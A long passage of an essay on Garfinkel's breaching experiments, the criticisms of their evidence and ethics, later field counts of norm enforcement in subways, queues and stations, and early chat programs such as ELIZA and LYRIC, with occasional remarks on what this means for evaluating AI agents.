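Many of the students discovered that they had a realistic chance of getting a lower price, and they planned to keep haggling, especially over expensive things. If an interviewer had asked them beforehand, they would probably have said that people don't haggle in such shops, though they had never tested what would happen if they did. Garfinkel suspected that this was common, and that the more important a rule seems, the more likely it is that people's knowledge of it comes from avoiding any test.

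## The dispute over what Garfinkel's breaches prove

When Garfinkel's students haggled in shops, the sales staff did not react as the sociology of the time predicted. Most of his other procedures upset people as he expected, and sociologists have disagreed ever since about what their reactions prove. Part of the dispute is about ethnomethodology, the field he founded, which studies the methods people use to make everyday life orderly and intelligible to one another. But several objections apply to anyone who breaks a convention and draws conclusions from the reaction.

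### Whether they were experiments

Garfinkel wrote in 1967 that his procedures were not, properly speaking, experimental. He called them demonstrations and described them as "aids to a sluggish imagination", a phrase he borrowed from the phenomenologist Herbert Spiegelberg. He later objected more strongly to the word "experiments". Michael Lynch, who studied with him in the 1970s, recounts in *Garfinkel's Praxeological "Experiments"* (2023) that Garfinkel told a visitor to his seminar in 1992 to call them "perspicuous settings" or "tutorial problems", or "exercises" when Garfinkel was in a bad mood. "I never call them experiments," Garfinkel said. Lynch points out that he had called them experiments decades earlier.

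Garfinkel had also written up some of the breaches as if they were experiments. Ruth Ayaß, in a chapter of Bergmann and Meyer's *Ethnomethodologie reloaded* (2021), notes that he labelled the participants S and E, for subject and experimenter, and presented the noughts-and-crosses results much as a psychologist would. She thinks this misled readers. In her view, the procedures tested no hypothesis, isolated no variable and established no facts about greetings, families or games. Garfinkel already had Schutz's description of the assumptions that make mutual understanding possible. The breaches showed that people have to maintain these assumptions together, in practice, and that one person can easily make them fail.

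Ayaß also denies that the procedures were about breaking norms in the usual sense. Someone who pushes into a queue breaks a norm, but everyone knows what he is doing, there is a word for it, and the person behind him can say "I was before you." She suggests that a real breaching procedure would be to stand in the queue with one's back to the person in front, or to wait and then leave on reaching the counter. Nobody has a ready response to either, because neither makes sense as queueing.

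If Ayaß is right, Garfinkel is a doubtful model for anyone who wants to find particular tacit norms. But the reactions did not fit her distinction neatly. Of the 247 players whose interpretations Garfinkel could classify, 103 said the student who moved their mark was cheating, so they did have a word for it. Many families also had sanctions ready, such as mockery or a threat to put the student out of the house. The same act can seem an ordinary offence to one person and nonsense to another, so an evaluator has to distinguish "I was before you", which points to a rule, from "Are you mad?", which may not.

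Sharrock (2023), in *"Experiments"—What are we Talking About?*, wishes that Garfinkel had never used the word "experiments". He complains that British sociologists carried out crass imitations, often "just pranks", in the two or three years after the 1967 book came out. Garfinkel had devised the originals to teach students elementary sociological concepts, and Sharrock thinks theorists have made far too much of them. He remembers reading about one assignment, which may never have taken place, that required students to shut themselves in a public toilet and hammer on the door. He doesn't say what this would have shown, and he asks more generally what anyone could claim from the results of any such procedure.

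Sharrock would prefer conceptual investigations, in the manner of the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Peter Winch. Such an investigation might ask what must be true for something to count as a promise or a game. We don't need a breaching experiment on 253 people to work out that a game in which you may move your opponent's marks is not noughts and crosses.

In *Rediscovering Garfinkel's "Experiments," Renewing Ethnomethodological Inquiry*, Sormani and vom Lehn (2023) defend the procedures without insisting on calling them experiments. They say that the breaches look odd only when taken out of context. Garfinkel meant them to let researchers investigate how people produce order in everyday life, and to challenge theories that discuss order only in the abstract. This seems to me the better view, because some of the results would have been hard to reach by reflection. A philosopher thinking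 about chess might well conclude that swapping two identical pieces changes nothing, yet when Garfinkel did this during games, his opponents tried to stop him.

The procedures also differ a good deal from one another. In an interview with Gerst and colleagues, *The Studies are Probably the Best Thing That Garfinkel Ever Wrote* (2019), Lynch likens them to practical jokes, which he means as praise. He also says that they don't always make the same point, and that Garfinkel changed his mind about what they showed. So an objection that defeats the boarder assignment may barely weaken the chess game.

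### How good the evidence was

Judged as an experiment, the evidence has obvious faults. Garfinkel had no control in which the students followed the norms, so nobody knows how much anger the same families would have shown in an ordinary hour. The amount may have been noticeable, since students who had only watched their families reported bickering. A control for the flat-tyre conversation would have been easy to arrange. The student could have asked a question that needed asking, such as whether the woman had got to work on time, and noted her reaction.

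In the everyday procedures, the students who committed the breach usually also wrote the report and handed it to the teacher who had set the task. Some reports never came in. Ayaß notes that besides the five students who refused to act as boarders, considerable numbers refused other assignments or gave reasons why those assignments had failed or could not be done. We can't tell which way the missing reports bias the results. Students may have avoided the relatives most likely to lose their temper, or they may have had nothing to report because nobody reacted.

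The tape recordings of the fake medical-school interview captured reactions that written reports could miss. One young man, on hearing how others had judged the boorish applicant, broke off halfway through the word "wrong" and said that his orientation was "all off". Another said that maybe he was tired, burst out laughing and wondered whether he had slept enough. Ayaß suspects that such laughter came more from despair than relief. In the noughts-and-crosses study, a player who only laughed counted as undisturbed or slightly disturbed, and there was no recording to check this against.

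Eric Livingston, who wrote with Garfinkel and Lynch in the early 1980s about astronomers finding a pulsar, makes a broader complaint in *Ethnomethodology's Broken Promise* (2025). He argues that Garfinkel did very little field research and seemed neither concerned about this nor particularly good at fieldwork. Nobody in the movement received rigorous training in it. Livingston concludes that ethnomethodologists never took up the close study of ongoing activities they had promised.

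The defence against these criticisms is that a demonstration needs fewer controls than an experiment. The woman in the car pool repeated the student's question back to him and called it crazy, so no control group is needed to show that she was reacting to it. The sociologist John Heritage, whom Ayaß quotes, observed that interactions broke down so fast and so completely that even Garfinkel was surprised. Using relatives as subjects is also partly justified, because only people who share a history with the student can expect him to rely on it. A stranger could not have been offended when he asked permission to open the refrigerator.

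Readers provide a further check. Ten Have (2005), in *The Notion of Member is the Heart of the Matter*, describes how Lynch and David Bogen defended their study of a political hearing by trusting a "community of readers" to recognise what was going on in the material, without proof from first principles. Garfinkel's reports also rely on readers' recognition. Someone who reads about the flat tyre can imagine being asked the question and probably feels a little of the irritation, which makes the reports persuasive to people who share the convention. This check helps much less when the one reacting is a language model, since no reader has experience of being one.

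### Inferring the rule from the reaction

Garfinkel sometimes recorded a conversation secretly and mentioned this casually partway through. People reacted as though he had broken an agreement, though there had been none. Lynch finds this paradoxical. In the 1950s, when Garfinkel used a hidden wire recorder, people did not think of being recorded as a possibility, so it is hard to say what they could have expected about it.

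Perhaps they had a general expectation that what they said was meant only for the people present, and the recorder violated it. Or perhaps they made up a rule on the spot, because they disliked what he had done, and then felt it had been there all along. Their protests would have sounded the same either way. The noughts-and-crosses players present a similar puzzle. When the experimenter put a mark on a line of the grid, opponents regularly objected that this was against the rules, but as Lynch observes, they invoked the rule only after the move, and nobody had stated it as a condition of play.

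This leads to the charge of circularity. A researcher sees that people are angry, infers that they hold a norm, and then uses the norm to explain their anger. If the anger is the only evidence for the norm, the explanation adds nothing. Normalising makes the problem worse. If the researcher takes one family's anger as evidence that they hold the norm, but another family's good humour as evidence only that they took the breach for a joke, then no reaction could count against the norm.

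The anger may also have another cause. People faced with a breach often asked whether the student was ill or crazy, and someone who fears for a friend's sanity can get upset without caring about any rule of conversation. Ayaß points out that many people kept trying to get back to normal, and that their frustration grew each time the experimenter blocked them. Most people get annoyed when somebody keeps thwarting them, whatever the issue. The student who asked her husband which shirts he meant may have annoyed him by breaking an expectancy, or just by being difficult for several turns in a row.

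Garfinkel would not have been embarrassed by the circle, since he thought everyone reasons this way, using what he called the documentary method of interpretation. People treat an event as a sign of an underlying pattern, and use what they know of the pattern to interpret the event. A mother who hears her son ask for a snack in a formal voice may decide that he is sulking, and then hear the voice as more evidence of sulking. Sociologists do the same, because they need their own common sense even to recognise a reply as angry, though common sense is what they want to study. Ten Have thinks this problem cannot be solved in principle and that researchers have to settle for practical compromises.

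In one compromise, which he takes from the sociologist Roy Turner, the researcher first uses ordinary understanding to recognise what people are doing, then tries to spell out what that understanding relied on. Conversation analysts also check their reading against what the participants say next. If one person treats a remark as an insult and the speaker quickly denies that it was one, both have shown how they understand the rule, so the researcher doesn't have to supply it. Some of Garfinkel's subjects gave this kind of evidence, such as the friend who protested that everyone understood what he was saying. It is good evidence but not conclusive, because people also invent reasons for their reactions afterwards.

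I think the better solution is to use the supposed norm to predict something other than the reaction that suggested it. If people object to secret recording, most of the protest should disappear when they learn about the recorder at the start. If the woman in the car pool was objecting to a needless question, an equally persistent question about something unclear should have annoyed her less.

Garfinkel ran no such comparisons, but two of his results make the argument slightly less circular. Players who interpreted the same move differently were disturbed to very different degrees, which suggests that the upset depended on an expectation and not just on having a mark erased. The haggling results show that a breach can also provide evidence against a supposed norm, since the sales staff stayed calm and it is hard to explain this by saying they took the whole thing as a joke.

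### Whether the results were trivial

Lewis Coser attacked ethnomethodology in his presidential address to the American Sociological Association, published as *Two Methods in Search of a Substance* (1975). The other method in his title was path analysis, a statistical technique for tracing, for example, how a father's occupation affects his son's. Coser thought enthusiasts for both methods cared more about procedure than about finding anything out. He said ethnomethodologists had formed a sect with its own jargon, and that most of the problems they studied were of an "embarrassing triviality".

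Coser took his main example from David Sudnow, who had written at length about how people glance at one another, including at someone crossing the road in front of a car. Coser said Sudnow's jargon conveyed nothing more than what he told his four-year-old grandson, which was to watch for passing cars. He also complained that Emanuel Schegloff had spent productive years on how people begin and end telephone calls. He mentioned by title the chapter that contains most of Garfinkel's everyday breaches, and allowed that such work might uncover something valuable, but he judged that what ethnomethodologists had found so far was "mostly dross". He made exceptions for a few studies, including Egon Bittner's of the police.

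Coser's more serious point was that ethnomethodologists ignored institutions and power. He argued that by asking only how people make sense of their lives, they neglected the forces that shape those lives and that people know little about. The criticism applies quite well to the boarder assignment. A father who tells his son to move out can do so because it is his house. Garfinkel's explanation, that the son had stopped relying on the family's shared knowledge, doesn't account for that power.

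The usual answer is that the breaches bear on a large question, how social order arises. Talcott Parsons, the leading American theorist of the time, held that people absorb norms and then act on them. Garfinkel objected that this view made people "judgmental dopes", and Ayaß reads the breaches as showing that people produce social order themselves, from one situation to the next. If so, the breaches are not trivial. But the relatives' anger can't settle the matter, because a follower of Parsons would also expect people to get angry when somebody broke a norm they had absorbed. The less famous cases are better evidence, because the chess players defended a rule that nobody could have taught them, and the sales staff didn't defend one that they were supposed to have absorbed.

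Ethnomethodologists have sometimes answered criticism without arguing about cases. Hammersley's *Understanding a Dispute About Ethnomethodology* (2019) examines how two of them responded to one critic, Paul Atkinson. Atkinson's 1988 review was largely appreciative and suggested that ethnomethodology and ordinary fieldwork could learn from each other. Sharrock and a colleague, Watson, rejected that suggestion in a conference paper three years later. They compared the two approaches to a drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, and said that ethnomethodologists and conventional fieldworkers were not studying the same thing.

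Hammersley complains that Watson and Sharrock mostly dismissed Atkinson's specific points without engaging with them, which made dialogue impossible. Watson and Sharrock also said that ethnomethodology was better than its rival at certain tasks, such as analysing identities in conversation. If two approaches can compete at the same task, an outsider can ask which does it better, so Coser was entitled to ask what the breaches had taught anybody.

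Coser and Livingston nearly contradict each other. Coser said in 1975 that ethnomethodologists were lost in minute details of everyday life, and Livingston, half a century later, says that they never properly examined those details. Livingston's complaint seems to me the more damaging one for the breaches. Small conventions can be well worth knowing, particularly for a newcomer who keeps breaking them, but only if somebody has carefully observed how people apply them.

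### The harm to people who had not agreed

In 1970 the sociologist Alvin Gouldner wrote, "The cry of pain, then, is Garfinkel's triumphal moment." In the passage, which Ayaß quotes, he says that Garfinkel felt free to inflict such pain on his students, their families, friends and passers-by, and encouraged others to do so too. Gouldner saw this as a readiness to treat people cruelly rather than as scientific detachment, with objectivity and sadism "delicately intertwined".

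Ayaß replies that Gouldner's criticism doesn't go deep enough, because the experimenters suffered as well. The students risked their own family relationships, were shouted at, and shared the bitter discovery that ordinary life rests on very little. This is true, but it hardly answers Gouldner, who had listed the students first among the victims. They were also doing coursework for a professor, which must have made it harder to refuse.

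Ayaß is more convincing when she describes how long the effects could last. She draws on Schutz's essay about the stranger, who loses trust in his usual ways of thinking and becomes uncertain and suspicious. A person cannot simply forget such an experience, and she notes that Garfinkel did not consider how it might linger as distrust. His reports contain signs that it did, such as the husband who stayed suspicious after his wife's confession.

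Some of the medical-school interviewees still believed the false story after the deception was explained to them. Garfinkel wrote that, to convince them, "whatever truth or lies that had to be told were told", so some may have been reassured by another lie.

Despite this, the procedures became a popular classroom exercise. Ayaß discusses a 2006 article in which Rafalovich recommends them for showing students that norms structure everyday life. Braswell objected in 2014 that it was wrong to have students do this and to use unsuspecting people as their material. Ayaß objects that teachers who use the exercise to illustrate existing norms have misunderstood Garfinkel. She too doubts whether beginners should carry out breaches, especially without the theory behind them, given the risks to everyone involved.

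Some ethnomethodologists studied their own trouble by putting themselves in situations where their usual ways of making sense would fail, or by taking on something difficult and unfamiliar. Hugh Mehan and Houston Wood called this "becoming the phenomenon" in 1975, and ten Have says researchers adopted it partly to avoid the practical and ethical problems of breaching. Sudnow learned to play jazz piano and described how he learned. Lawrence Wieder studied a halfway house for paroled drug addicts, where residents taught him to interpret events through a "convict code".

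This spares the public, but it changes what a researcher can find out. Sudnow could report how a beginner learns, but not how an unsuspecting person reacts to a breach. Wieder's position was closer to that of an AI agent in a new group, which has to learn the local rules from people who already know them. An evaluator can also put an agent among simulated people and let it offend them freely. Gouldner's objection mostly doesn't apply there, but it does apply when real people read the agent's messages without knowing about the test.

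### What each objection defeats

How much these objections matter depends on what a researcher wants to claim. A good demonstration with a few clear cases can establish the modest claim that some people will enforce a rule nobody has stated. Claims about how many people enforce the rule, how strongly, or whether they would forgive a friend more readily than a stranger require measurement.

The lack of a control and the reliance on students' reports rule out most measurements of that kind. They do little harm to the demonstrations, because one woman snapping that a flat tyre is a flat tyre is enough to show that the question can give offence. Circularity weakens both the measurements and the demonstrations. Without a comparison, a count of angry replies cannot measure any particular norm, since some of the anger may be about rudeness or obstruction. A demonstration still holds only if the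 person's own words, or the details of the case, point to one rule over the others. The chess players' protests meet this condition, but the anger of a family who merely found the student rude does not.

Triviality, however, is mainly a problem for demonstrations. Once everyone agrees that people dislike having their marks erased, showing it again adds little, and Sharrock could add that we might have worked it out by thinking about games. A measurement can still be informative when the convention is obvious. For example, few people could say how often someone speaks up about queue-jumping, even though everyone knows that people object to it.

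Harm affects whether a researcher may collect the evidence, but not whether either kind of claim is true. It can still spoil the evidence if people who have learned of the deception are angry about the deception rather than the breach. An evaluator who reports that people object more to an AI agent than to a person who does the same thing is making a comparison that Garfinkel's work cannot support.

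## Counting objections in subways, queues and stations

Garfinkel rarely varied a breach to see whether the reactions would change. The American psychologist Stanley Milgram began doing so in the 1970s to study the unspoken rules that strangers in a city follow. His students broke two of these rules in New York, and economists later broke others in the railway stations of Athens and Cologne. They repeated each breach dozens of times and counted what people did. These counts can rule out some explanations of a reaction, and they show how often people who mind a breach say nothing about it.

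### Asking for a seat

On the New York subway, a seat belongs to whoever reaches it first, and passengers don't ask one another to get up. Luo (2004), in *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat?*, traces Milgram's experiment to a complaint from Milgram's mother-in-law that nobody had offered her a seat. Milgram wondered what would have happened if she had asked for one. He suggested that a class of graduate students find out, but they recoiled. One volunteer promised to make twenty requests but stopped after fourteen because it was too difficult.

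In the spring of 1972, ten students went into the subway in pairs, one to ask passengers for their seats and the other to observe. Milgram and John Sabini published the results in 1978. In the basic version, the student said only, "Excuse me. May I have your seat?" Of the 41 passengers asked this way, 68% got up or moved over.

Passengers who gave up their seats may have assumed that anyone who asked must be ill, been too surprised to think of a refusal, or found it hard to say no to someone's face. Three variations help separate these explanations. In one, the student held a paperback mystery and added, "I can't read my book standing up," which made illness an unlikely reason. In another, the student first asked the partner, loudly and as if they were strangers, whether it would be all right to ask someone for a seat. The passenger overheard this and had a moment to prepare. In the third,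 the student handed over the request in writing. Luo reports that 38% of passengers gave up their seats to the student with the book, 42% after the overheard warning, and about half after the written request.

Passengers gave up their seats less often when they heard a weak reason than when they heard none, presumably because those who heard none could imagine a better one that made the request seem normal. But about four in ten still gave their seats to someone who only wanted to read, so neither imagined illness nor surprise can fully explain why passengers agreed.

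The students reacted more strongly than most of the passengers. One told Luo she had been afraid she would throw up. Milgram had dismissed his students' fears, but when he tried asking for a seat himself, the words seemed "lodged in my trachea". Once he had taken a man's seat, he felt a need to justify the request by his behaviour. His head sank between his knees and he felt himself turn pale.

Counting only objections might understate the rule against asking for a seat. The students' nausea suggests that they had absorbed a strong rule, though it doesn't show that other passengers would enforce it. Garfinkel's hagglers were also afraid beforehand, and the sales staff hardly reacted. Some subway passengers did impose sanctions. An elderly woman told one student that if he were sitting and she were standing, she could reasonably ask him for his seat, but that she wasn't going to give him hers.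 Another passenger lectured him on his manners.

The distress also affected the experiment. The student who had felt sick later wondered whether passengers had given her a seat because she looked ill. Another of Milgram's students, who tried the request some years later, turned so white that the man he was asking jumped up and put him in the seat. So the bare request may have worked well partly because the people making it looked ill. Comparing an AI agent with a human baseline would raise a similar problem if the person blushed or stammered while breaking the norm and the agent didn't.

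Two reporters repeated the request in 2004, and 13 of 15 passengers gave up their seats. Luo took this as a sign that New Yorkers had mellowed, but admitted that the test was far from scientific. With only 15 requests, the true rate could have been from about 60% to 98%, a range that includes the 68% found in 1972.

Even a well-controlled comparison may not show why people behaved differently. Nautilus' *Seeing a superhero on the subway makes people more likely to surrender* describes an experiment in which a woman wearing a false pregnancy belly boarded crowded metro cars in Milan. Passengers offered her a seat 38% of the time without Batman present, and more than 67% of the time when a man dressed as Batman got on by another door. Batman evidently had an effect, but the researchers could not rule out that he simply reminded people of chivalry.

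### Pushing into a queue

In 1978 Milgram's graduate students pushed into queues at railway stations, betting shops and other places in New York. Milgram and three co-authors described the experiment in an article published in 1986, after his death. *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* gives the number of queues as 129. Either one or two intruders pushed in, with zero, one or two confederates standing behind them. The confederates acted like ordinary people in the queue and did not object. This made six conditions, with at least twenty trials in each.

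*Investigating Human Interaction through Mathematical Analysis* (Brintzenhofe, 2023) uses Milgram's papers at Yale to reanalyse the experiment. Observers had noted whether people showed disapproval indirectly, objected aloud or took physical action. With one intruder and no confederates, the person directly behind objected in 8 of 22 trials (36%). With two intruders, that person objected in 20 of 23 (87%). The objections were also more forceful, with more attempts to eject the intruders.

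With two intruders, at least one person in the queue objected in 21 of the 23 queues (91%). Apparently there was only one queue in which somebody else objected while the person directly behind the intruders kept quiet. Psychology in Action's *Milgram's Other Work* adds that people behind the intruder protested more than people in front, which suggests that self-interest matters, because an intrusion delays only those behind it. People in front may also not have noticed the intrusion.

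Objections were more than twice as common with two intruders as with one, but the second intruder may not explain the whole difference, because the trials also differed in location and queue length. Brintzenhofe shows that 18 of the 23 two-intruder trials took place at the Grand Central ticket counter, where people had trains to catch, while the students spread the one-intruder trials over eight locations. The person directly behind a lone intruder was last in the queue in 8 of the 22 trials, but this never happened with two intruders.

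In a 1992 study whose figures Brintzenhofe reproduces, Bernd Schmitt and colleagues had a single intruder enter the queue at the Grand Central ticket counter in each of 120 trials. In half of the trials, the intruder acted as a friend of someone already waiting. The researchers also varied whether the person directly behind the intruder was last in the queue or had two confederates behind them. They ran thirty trials of each combination and recorded how often that person objected.

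| How the intruder joined | Person was last in the queue | Two people stood behind the person |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed in as a stranger | 37% | 60% |
| Joined as a "friend" of someone ahead | 10% | 13% |

People objected about four times as often when a stranger joined the queue as when a friend did, though both caused the same delay. So most of the objections depended on whether the intruder seemed to have a right to be there. People who had others waiting behind them also objected to strangers more often, perhaps because they felt responsible for those others, but with thirty trials in each cell that difference could be chance.

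Milgram and his co-authors had also concluded that "cost alone cannot account for all our results." *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers* (Jarrett, 2008) notes that people were far more likely to react to someone who pushed in right in front of them than to someone who pushed in several places ahead, though both would delay them equally. People in a queue seem to treat an intrusion as the concern of whoever is directly behind it.

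This may be why objections fell when passive confederates stood between the intruder and the next real member of the queue. That person may have thought objecting was somebody else's job. Or, as Brintzenhofe and Psychology in Action both suggest, they may have taken the confederates' silence as a sign that the intrusion was acceptable. The confederates also increased the distance to the intruder, so the experiment can't fully separate these explanations. Whichever is right, one person's silence can lead to more silence further back, so ten silent people in a queue are not ten independent pieces of evidence that the intrusion was acceptable.

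Some of the people who stayed quiet probably did mind. Jarrett reports that when Marie Helweg-Larsen and Barbara LoMonaco surveyed U2 fans about queueing for concerts, the fans said they would be just as upset by someone who pushed in behind them as by someone who pushed in ahead. Someone pushing in behind them would not make them wait longer, and in Milgram's queues people ahead of the intruder were less likely to object than people behind.

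### Standing on the wrong side of the escalator

In *Norm enforcement in the city*, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) studied how often people correct a stranger when they gain almost nothing by it, unlike someone defending a place in a queue. They staged 300 violations in the main metro station in Athens. In half of them, a team member stood still on the left of an escalator, where people are supposed to walk, and blocked the passenger behind for about eight seconds. The violator moved only when asked a second time, and the researchers counted only passengers who insisted, because they wanted to study people who would go to some trouble to enforce a norm. In the other half, the violator dropped a plastic bottle or a ball of coloured paper a few metres in front of a passenger. Each violation took place in front of one particular passenger, who therefore found it harder to leave the objection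 to someone else.

Passengers enforced the escalator norm in 29 of 150 cases (19.3%) and the littering norm in 6 of 150 (4%). Another eight asked the violator on the escalator to move but gave up when ignored. Across both norms, which are well established, passengers who saw a violation did not enforce the norm in nearly nine out of ten cases.

A researcher caught up with the people who had objected on the escalator and asked them why. Of the 23 who answered, 17 said that standing on the left was wrong or that they wanted the violator to know better next time. Five said only that they were in a hurry. People may prefer to give a principled reason for objecting, but the researchers had other reasons to think that haste mattered little, since they had picked short escalators with stairs beside them, avoided the morning rush, and let hurried passengers go ahead before they began.

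To understand the majority who said nothing, the researchers described one of the violations to each of 150 other passengers. Of those asked about littering, 90.7% said it would bother them "quite a lot" or "a lot", compared with 45.5% of those asked about blocking the escalator. Yet littering drew a rebuke only about a fifth as often, so counting rebukes would rank the two norms in the wrong order.

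The most common reason for keeping quiet was fear that the violator would retaliate. Among people who would mind the violation but not confront the violator, 72% of those asked about littering and 45% of those asked about the escalator gave this reason. Some said that they disliked punishing people, that cleaners would deal with the litter or that eight seconds didn't matter. Only 15% of those asked about the escalator said they would keep quiet because there was no such norm, and hardly anyone said this about littering.

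Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest that people are more afraid of litterers than of people who block escalators because everybody knows the rule against littering. Most respondents (89.3%) thought that most or all passengers knew it, while only a third thought the same of the escalator rule. Someone blocking an escalator may be a tourist who will apologise and move, whereas someone who drops a bottle in a spotless station presumably doesn't care what others think and may become hostile. The explanation is plausible, and respondents who thought a norm was better known were less willing to enforce it, though the correlation was weak (−0.18).

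These reasons came from people imagining the scene, not from the passengers who stayed silent in the experiment. They also overestimated their own willingness to confront violators, or at least that of passengers like them. 29.3% said they would confront someone blocking the escalator and 18.7% said they would confront a litterer, well above the rates in the experiment.

People's own behavior can be better evidence of a norm than whether they correct others. The researchers saw nobody else drop litter during the four days of the experiment. Of the passengers who said nothing on the escalator, 90.9% continued walking up the left side as soon as the violator moved over. The escalator result is weaker evidence, since many of these passengers had presumably chosen the left because they wanted to walk.

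The metro results differ sharply from those of laboratory games in which players can pay to reduce the earnings of someone who contributes too little to a common pot. In one set of games played in Athens, 88.6% of players punished somebody at least once. They had several rounds to do it, so the figures are not directly comparable, but in most such games the person punished also cannot retaliate. Similarly, if members of a simulated group chat risk nothing by scolding, they may scold far more often than real members would.

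### Withheld help and gossip

Berger and Hevenstone (2016), in *Norm enforcement in the city revisited*, followed up the Athens study with littering experiments in Switzerland and New York and recorded a wider range of reactions. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, someone intervened directly in 10% of the Swiss cases and 4% of the New York ones, similar to the rate in Athens. But nearly half of the Swiss cases drew some reaction. In a quarter, people shook their heads or muttered to friends, and in 13% they picked up the litter themselves. Counting only direct interventions would have missed about four fifths of the reactions in Switzerland and an even larger share in New York, where a third of cases drew a reaction. People were less likely to challenge a litterer in run-down surroundings.

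A sanction can also be a failure to act, which an observer can detect only by comparison. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach studied this in *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (2014) by giving bystanders a chance to withhold help from someone who had just littered. They returned to the idea in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (2016), where actors dropped litter near lone passengers at two stations in Cologne. In about half of the 404 trials, the actor then let some books fall out of her bag.

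When she dropped books after littering, about 12% of passengers helped her pick them up, compared with 42.9% in the earlier experiment, where the woman had not littered. Garfinkel's studies lacked a compliant control of this kind. Without it, the 12% figure might only mean that few people in Cologne help strangers with books. The comparison implies that about thirty in every hundred passengers withheld help they would otherwise have given. Only 9.4% rebuked the litterer in these trials, compared with 19.8% when no books fell. It seems that some people who would have rebuked her withheld help instead.

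The title of the 2016 article refers to its finding that worse littering did not draw more rebukes. Some actors dropped an empty coffee cup, and others dropped a large paper bag of rubbish that included the same kind of cup. Passengers in a survey said that the bag was worse and deserved a stronger reprimand. Yet the rates of direct rebuke were almost identical, at 14.9% for the cup and 14.4% for the bag, and the rates of help hardly differed either. Fear again offers a partial explanation, since among people who would mind but not intervene, 54% feared retaliation over the cup and 67% over the bag. In *Neural architecture of social punishment*, by contrast, people responded to imaginary cases of queue-jumping, where a rebuke carried no risk, and became readier to punish as the violation affected more people.

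People who know the offender have further options. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) had 257 Dutch adults report every day for two weeks on behaviour they had found immoral or improper. Participants told someone else in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%. These figures are self-reported, and the responses could overlap. Confrontation was much more common than in the metro, partly because many of the offenders were friends, relatives or colleagues. Participants were more likely to confront people they valued, and much more likely to do so when they were the victims. Being the victim may also help explain why people in Milgram's queues objected so much more often than those who saw a stranger drop a bottle.

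Participants who considered the offence more serious were more likely to gossip about the offender or avoid them, and less likely to confront them. People with less power than the offender also preferred gossip to confrontation. An evaluator who studies an AI agent in a workplace chat could easily miss such reactions. If two junior employees complain about the agent over lunch and stop asking it questions, the chat log will contain no objection.

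## Early machines that broke conventions: chat programs, a cheating robot and a car with a hidden driver

The rule-breakers in the studies of queues and stations were all people, but machines have been breaking conventions since the 1960s, when programs first held typed conversations. Garfinkel was among the first to study what happened. Decades later, other researchers built a robot that cheated at a children's game and sent out a car that seemed to have no driver. Someone who reacts to a machine may be objecting to a broken norm, but they may also just be startled by something new or think the machine isn't working properly. This ambiguity hardly comes up when the rule-breaker is a person at a ticket counter.

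### Garfinkel and the chat programs

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, often called the first chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), he wanted a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret conversation, and had not set out to invent a chatbot. ELIZA searched what the user typed for keywords and assembled a reply by following a separate script. In the best-known script, DOCTOR, it played the kind of psychotherapist who mostly restates clients' remarks. If someone mentioned their mother, ELIZA asked about their family, and if it found no keyword, it could reply with a stock phrase like "Please go on."

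Many of these replies would be breaches in an ordinary conversation, but ELIZA's users carried on typing even when its questions were as empty as the one about the flat tyre. Weizenbaum attributed this to ELIZA's role as a therapist. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and he says "Tell me about boats", you assume he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Because the script cast ELIZA as a therapist, users had a way to normalise its odd questions from the start.

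Some users thought ELIZA was intelligent, and some of Weizenbaum's office staff, who knew it was a program, still wanted time alone with it. Weizenbaum put this down to "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Garfinkel thought ordinary habits of conversation were enough to explain it. Since 1946 he had been running experiments in which people received random answers to their questions. In a version from the late 1950s, which he presented as a new approach to psychotherapy, participants asked a counsellor yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem. The counsellor's answers were random, but the participants took them as advice. When an answer puzzled them, they tried to work out what the counsellor had in mind, sometimes by asking another question.

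Garfinkel thought ELIZA's users were doing the same work. At a recorded meeting at Harvard in March 1968, he said that the program supplied only half of each exchange and that nobody could understand what it was doing "until you get the other violinist". ELIZA produced a line of text, and the user found a way to read it as a reply. People do this for one another all the time, because they treat a partner in conversation as competent until something shows otherwise. So they seem to extend Garfinkel's kind of trust to a machine, at least provisionally.

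Grand Text Auto (2008) quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who noticed that many people avoided questions they knew would confuse ELIZA. She thought they wanted to keep up the illusion that it could respond to them. Others did everything they could to trick the program and expose it as a machine. A conversation may therefore run smoothly because of the user's tact more than the program's competence.

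Garfinkel saw that programs like this could be useful for research. In a 1966 grant proposal to the US Air Force, he pointed out that the analyst can read the rules the machine follows while the user cannot. He also suggested varying what users believed about their partner, for example by telling some it was a person and others it was a machine. An experimenter could then keep the words the same and see whether reactions depended on who users thought had said them.

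He never ran that experiment. In early 1969, at the University of California, Los Angeles, he and his student William Korn worked with LYRIC, a program meant to teach physics and mathematics, and tried to make its conversations fail. In one run Garfinkel typed little except "Uh", "Well" and long rows of dots. A person would probably have waited, or asked what was wrong. LYRIC replied to "Well" that it understood perfectly and wanted to hear more. When Garfinkel typed that he was thinking about what to tell it, the program asked what he thought about it. Finally it replied that its opinion wasn't important, and the words "MACHINE DOWN" appeared.

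Several other runs ended the same way, but in one, Korn answered LYRIC's questions with the words of a Beatles song until the program printed an apology and a message that it had to return control to its supervisor. He also wrote a script that responded "Your what?" when the user typed "my", so a user who confided that he was having problems with his mother got a ridiculous answer. Two other scripts made the replies partly random.

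"MACHINE DOWN" may mean that the program crashed or that it shut itself down. Neither would count as a sanction for the purpose of finding norms. LYRIC continued through one hesitation after another and then stopped, which shows where its script ran out but not what it expected of a partner. The runs also don't show how unsuspecting users would have behaved, because Garfinkel and Korn did the typing themselves. Fifteen printouts survive, and the work probably ended because nobody funded it.

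Garfinkel noted on one of the printouts that a finished transcript differs from a conversation that someone is living through for the first time. A reader can see that LYRIC never recovered, while the person at the keyboard could still hope that the next line would make sense of the last one. An evaluator who labels an AI agent's chat log afterwards has the same hindsight, and may mark a breach where nobody in the conversation had yet noticed one.

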